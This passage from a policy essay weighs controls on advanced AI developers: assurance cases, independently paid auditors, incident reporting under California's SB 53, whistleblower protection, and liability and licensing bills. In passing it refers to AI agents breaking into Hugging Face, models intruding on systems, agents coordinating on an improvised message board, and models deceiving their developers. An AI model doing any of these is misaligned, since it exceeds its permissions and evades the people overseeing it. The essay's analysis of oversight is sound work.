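Google DeepMind's safety cases are one kind of assurance case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The council's main claim might be that no more than 50 urgent households a year will wait by mistake. That rests on two smaller claims: that the model misses no more than 200 urgent cases a year, and that caseworkers catch at least three-quarters of those. The trial supports both. When managers ban overrides, the second claim fails, and readers of the case can see that the main claim fails with it. Separate reports on the model and on staff training would show this much less clearly.

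Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the people who want to launch a system. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and nuclear operators use them too.

But a well-organised assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, which was only a few years old, was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. This was partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. An assurance case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to find its flaws, preferably someone the developer doesn't employ.

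### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The best evidence for any measure discussed here comes from an experiment on pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 factories. For about half of them, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings.

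Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Remeasuring smoke is also much easier than rechecking whether a model will deceive its users. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect AI auditors to be less eager than other auditors to please their clients.

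Current US plans mostly leave that relationship unchanged. The six companies that made promises to the White House will each hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rule would stop developers from paying for a particular result, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please them in order to be rehired.

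Barkett and colleagues propose that outside evaluators should have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, funding from another source, and freedom to publish. A levy on developers could provide the funding. Evaluators should also be able to choose what they examine, since OpenAI limited its outside reviewers to one week of the events around the Hugging Face breach.

Auditors may not know enough to use that access. As Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate advanced models mostly by building them, so most of the expertise is inside the companies. Auditors who come from those companies will know more but may be less independent. Giving outsiders access to a valuable model also gives thieves another target. These are reasons to pay for a small number of skilled auditors with secure facilities rather than require a full audit of every system.

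### Incident reports and investigations

Outsiders also need to know when something goes wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on similar subjects, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

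California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report the breach. A better law would also cover near misses and tests that affect outsiders.

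Aviation has a more developed system. The NTSB, which is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, investigates accidents and publishes its findings but cannot punish anyone. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for investigators to concentrate on causes. Pilots can also report their own mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, in return for limited protection from penalties. This counters false assurance, because each reported near miss becomes evidence of danger.

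Flying became far safer in the decades after these systems began, but engines, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from investigation. The cost is modest, since the NTSB has roughly 400 staff for accidents in every kind of transport.

Reporting requirements could penalise companies that are honest about incidents. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching its own records, and a company that hadn't looked would have had nothing to report. A law should therefore penalise hiding an incident, or failing to look for one, more heavily than having one.

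### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information that every formal channel has missed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Fraud involves concealment, so the findings apply more to Robodebt than to Challenger.

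SB 53 bans advanced AI developers from retaliating against some employees who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the protection against retaliation covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed agents using an improvised message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected breaches of the law.

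Whistleblowing protection places little burden on companies, although they will have to deal with some mistaken or malicious reports. It is a poor substitute for a working safety team, because it depends on one person taking a serious risk after the normal channels have failed.

### Liability and licensing

Lawmakers can also change what it costs a company to cause harm, or require the company to get permission before releasing a model. Congress is considering both. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Sponsors have since put forward stronger proposals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

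| Law or proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Who checks the model | Can the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer, under its own published framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in the House | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval first |
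| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, and models must meet government standards |

SB 53 turns a developer's voluntary promises into enforceable ones, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so a developer can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three proposals. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would add incident reporting and civil penalties, and states could still adopt stronger rules. The government could also require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to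 halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately. Any proposal that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January would have to start again in the next Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the "imminent" standard is hard to meet for a model that nobody has used yet.

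Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer before anyone is harmed. It only works if the licensing body understands the product, and the regulator's lack of understanding was part of the problem with the 737 MAX.

Liability requires less expertise from the government, because courts act after the harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would have given OpenAI a financial reason to watch its agents more closely. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue.

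The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent when victims never learn that a model was involved. Insurance may not fill the gap either. American Banker cites a report that generative-AI lawsuits in the US grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage. Liability can also discourage people from writing warnings down, since a lawyer may later use them as evidence in court.

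SB 53 and the three federal proposals deal with companies that build the most advanced models, so they would not help the 150 households harmed by the council's rule against overrides. In the US, cases like that still depend on ordinary laws on discrimination, consumer protection and public services.

### Good controls that become rituals

Experience with surgical checklists suggests that a successful control may work less well once it becomes compulsory. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a short safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of them, nearly all of which reported very high compliance, and found no significant fall in deaths. The first study had no separate comparison group, so it may have exaggerated the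 benefit. But some Ontario teams probably also ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

Every measure described here could also become a formality. A safety head might sign whatever they are sent, and a team might copy last year's assurance case. Kroll and colleagues already describe much of the auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because organisations drift towards danger while following their rules.

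A new reporting channel won't do much for a company's safety culture if the first person to delay a profitable launch for safety reasons then misses a promotion. Staff learn what their employer values by watching what happens to that person.

A practical way to find controls that have become rituals is to count how often they have changed a decision. If a safety team has reviewed 60 launches without delaying or altering any of them, either the company builds very safe systems or the reviews are ineffective. An auditor could find out which by giving the team a system with a known fault to review. A quota of delays would be a mistake, because the team would then delay launches for trivial reasons to meet it.

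### The case against adding controls

More controls can also do harm, especially to small firms, because much of the cost is fixed. A $100,000 audit costs 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 10% for one that earns $1 million. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the developer's size for this reason. But size is an imperfect guide to risk, because a firm with five employees could sell its housing model to 30 councils.

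Delaying the release of a useful model can also cause deaths. Suppose a hospital has a model that spots dangerous infections early and would save five lives a month. A three-month review would lead to 15 preventable deaths. If the review has a 1 in 10 chance of catching a serious fault, the delay is justified only if that fault would otherwise have killed more than 150 people. For many medical tools, a limited launch with close monitoring would be better than a long review. The calculation is different for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the possible harm is far larger and nobody could undo it.

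The American Enterprise Institute argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling companies which tests to run, but a weaker one against rules about who pays the auditor or who can stop a launch. Those arrangements don't depend on the technology and have caused trouble since at least the 1980s.

### Which measures to adopt first

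Independent assignment and payment of auditors should come first for systems that can do serious harm, because it is the only measure here with strong experimental evidence of an effect on the harm itself. The evidence for a safety team with its own budget and the power to stop a release is weaker, because it comes from disasters. But such a team would directly address a problem seen in most of the AI failures that outsiders know about, where somebody saw a warning and nothing obliged the organisation to pause. Incident reporting has a less certain effect, but it is cheap, and without it nobody will be able to judge whether the other measures work.

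STPA and assurance cases help people think through a complicated system, and they are worth the effort when someone independent reads the result. Licensing makes most sense for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, provided the regulator can hire people who understand them. Of these measures, appointed critics have the weakest support.

A small firm can't afford most of these measures. It can still write down, before testing begins, which result would make it cancel the launch, and give its customer a copy.
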